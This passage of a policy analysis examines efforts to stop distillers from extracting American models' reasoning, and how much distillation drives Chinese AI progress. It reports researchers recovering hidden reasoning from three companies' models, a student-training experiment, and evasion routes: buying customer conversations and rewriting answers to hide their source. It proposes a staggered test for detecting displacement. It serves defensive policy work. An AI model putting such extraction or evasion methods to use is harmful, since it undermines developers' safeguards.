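This fall is not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counted what distillers took, so its figure could fall because they lost interest. OpenAI used test attackers, so its result doesn't depend on how hard real distillers were trying that month, but it does depend on whether the test attackers are as inventive as real ones. OpenAI also acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and said the pace had increased significantly over the summer. That increase could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

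Outsiders have made one useful check. Independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July, then reported the flaw to all three companies. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. This is good evidence that the companies closed one route, but little evidence about other routes.

A distiller that can't see a model's reasoning can still train on its answers and summaries, and experiments differ on how much less effective this is. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Meta model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the outputs of GPT, Claude and Gemini models and tested it on two sets of maths problems.

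| Training material | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning traces | 52 to 55% | 12 to 16% |

Nearly all the improvement on GSM8K depended on the traces, but on MATH the student got at least two thirds of its improvement from questions and answers alone. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than full traces. A large student that can already solve most of these problems might respond differently.

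OpenAI compared two copies of one student model on cybersecurity tasks. One learned from the teacher's exact reasoning and the other from what users normally see, including summaries. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only at the highest level of computing power tested, and the other copy did better at lower levels. OpenAI still concluded that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skills. But a 99 per cent fall in extracted reasoning need not reduce the student's gains by 99 per cent.

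### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

Even if developers could stop extraction, the effect on Chinese models would depend on how much distillation contributed to them. The sources quoted by Khaleej Times disagreed about whether distillation was the main reason for the narrower gap or one factor among several. In February, Anthropic had said that advances by the developers it accused depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Just Security claimed only that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which is consistent with both views.

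These statements are vague. If distillation contributed 30 per cent of the progress and four other factors contributed 17 or 18 per cent each, it could be described as either the main reason or one factor among several. The people making the claims also have a stake in them, since American officials want support for controls and Chinese developers want credit for their engineering.

Interconnects used Anthropic's February figures to estimate how much the extraction contributed. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of such material in one stage of training. The estimate depends heavily on how long the exchanges were. At 2,000 tokens each, the total would be about 33 billion.

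Interconnects concluded that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but that distillation was not crucial to what these companies achieved after initial training. One reason is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a teacher's answers can't replace the student's own attempts. Training on a strong teacher's answers also sometimes makes a student worse. But the estimate covers only what Anthropic had disclosed by February, so it leaves out other teachers and the later campaigns that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

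A developer's computing power also limits what it can achieve through distillation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances by the leading models mainly to more computing power for training, with only modest contributions from shared techniques or a developer's own methods. It finds that technical progress matters most for models behind the leaders, as student models usually are. A company is therefore unlikely to lead the field through distillation, but it could quite plausibly use it to follow more cheaply.

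Suppose Chinese models were once 12 months behind American ones and are now six months behind. If distillation explains two thirds of that six-month gain, a perfect policy could widen the gap to 10 months. If it explains a fifth, the gap would widen to a little over seven months.

Both figures are upper limits, because a company that loses access to Claude's answers would find substitutes, such as generating training data with its own model, using open-weight teachers or paying experts to write examples. The policy would also affect only future models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs collected and the computing power available for training. Chip controls could therefore add to the effect of preventing extraction, though they would also make distillation more attractive to companies short of chips.

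Preventing extraction could have a larger benefit for a particular skill than for the average capability gap. Anthropic accuses Zhipu (Z.AI) of distilling American models' hacking abilities while developing GLM-5.3, which a US government testing centre assessed as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. If the accusation is right, preventing extraction might delay such abilities even if it had little effect on general chatbots. A government worried about cyberattacks should therefore track models' cyber scores separately from their average scores.

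### A test for displacement and bought data

Three developers planning to introduce the same defence could test it by drawing lots for their start dates, so that A starts in March, B in June and C in September. A neutral organisation would count suspected extraction at all three using one definition. If the defence works without driving distillers to other developers, the count falls at each developer when it introduces the defence and stays level at the others. If distillers move, the count at B and C rises in March. If all three developers started in the same week and extraction fell, the defence may have worked, or a large distiller may have finished collecting.

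These counts would miss conversations that distillers buy from a developer's customers. To find those, each developer could use the coin-toss test for proving that a student learned from particular answers, making separate random choices for suspected accounts and for each large business customer. With 10,000 customers, a new student would by luck match the choices for several of them on more than 550 of 1,000 questions, so the developer should require at least 600 matches.

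| Suspected extraction at A | At B and C | What new students match | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls | stays level | no recent answers | a real fall |
| falls | rises | answers B and C sent to suspected accounts | displacement |
| falls | stays level | answers A sent to one business customer | bought conversations, or a customer that was distilling undetected |

In the last case, the developer would know which customer to investigate. But a distiller could hide the pattern by having another model rewrite every answer, and the testers would have to wait months for the next student models. The developers would also have to give the neutral organisation figures showing how much extraction they had failed to stop.
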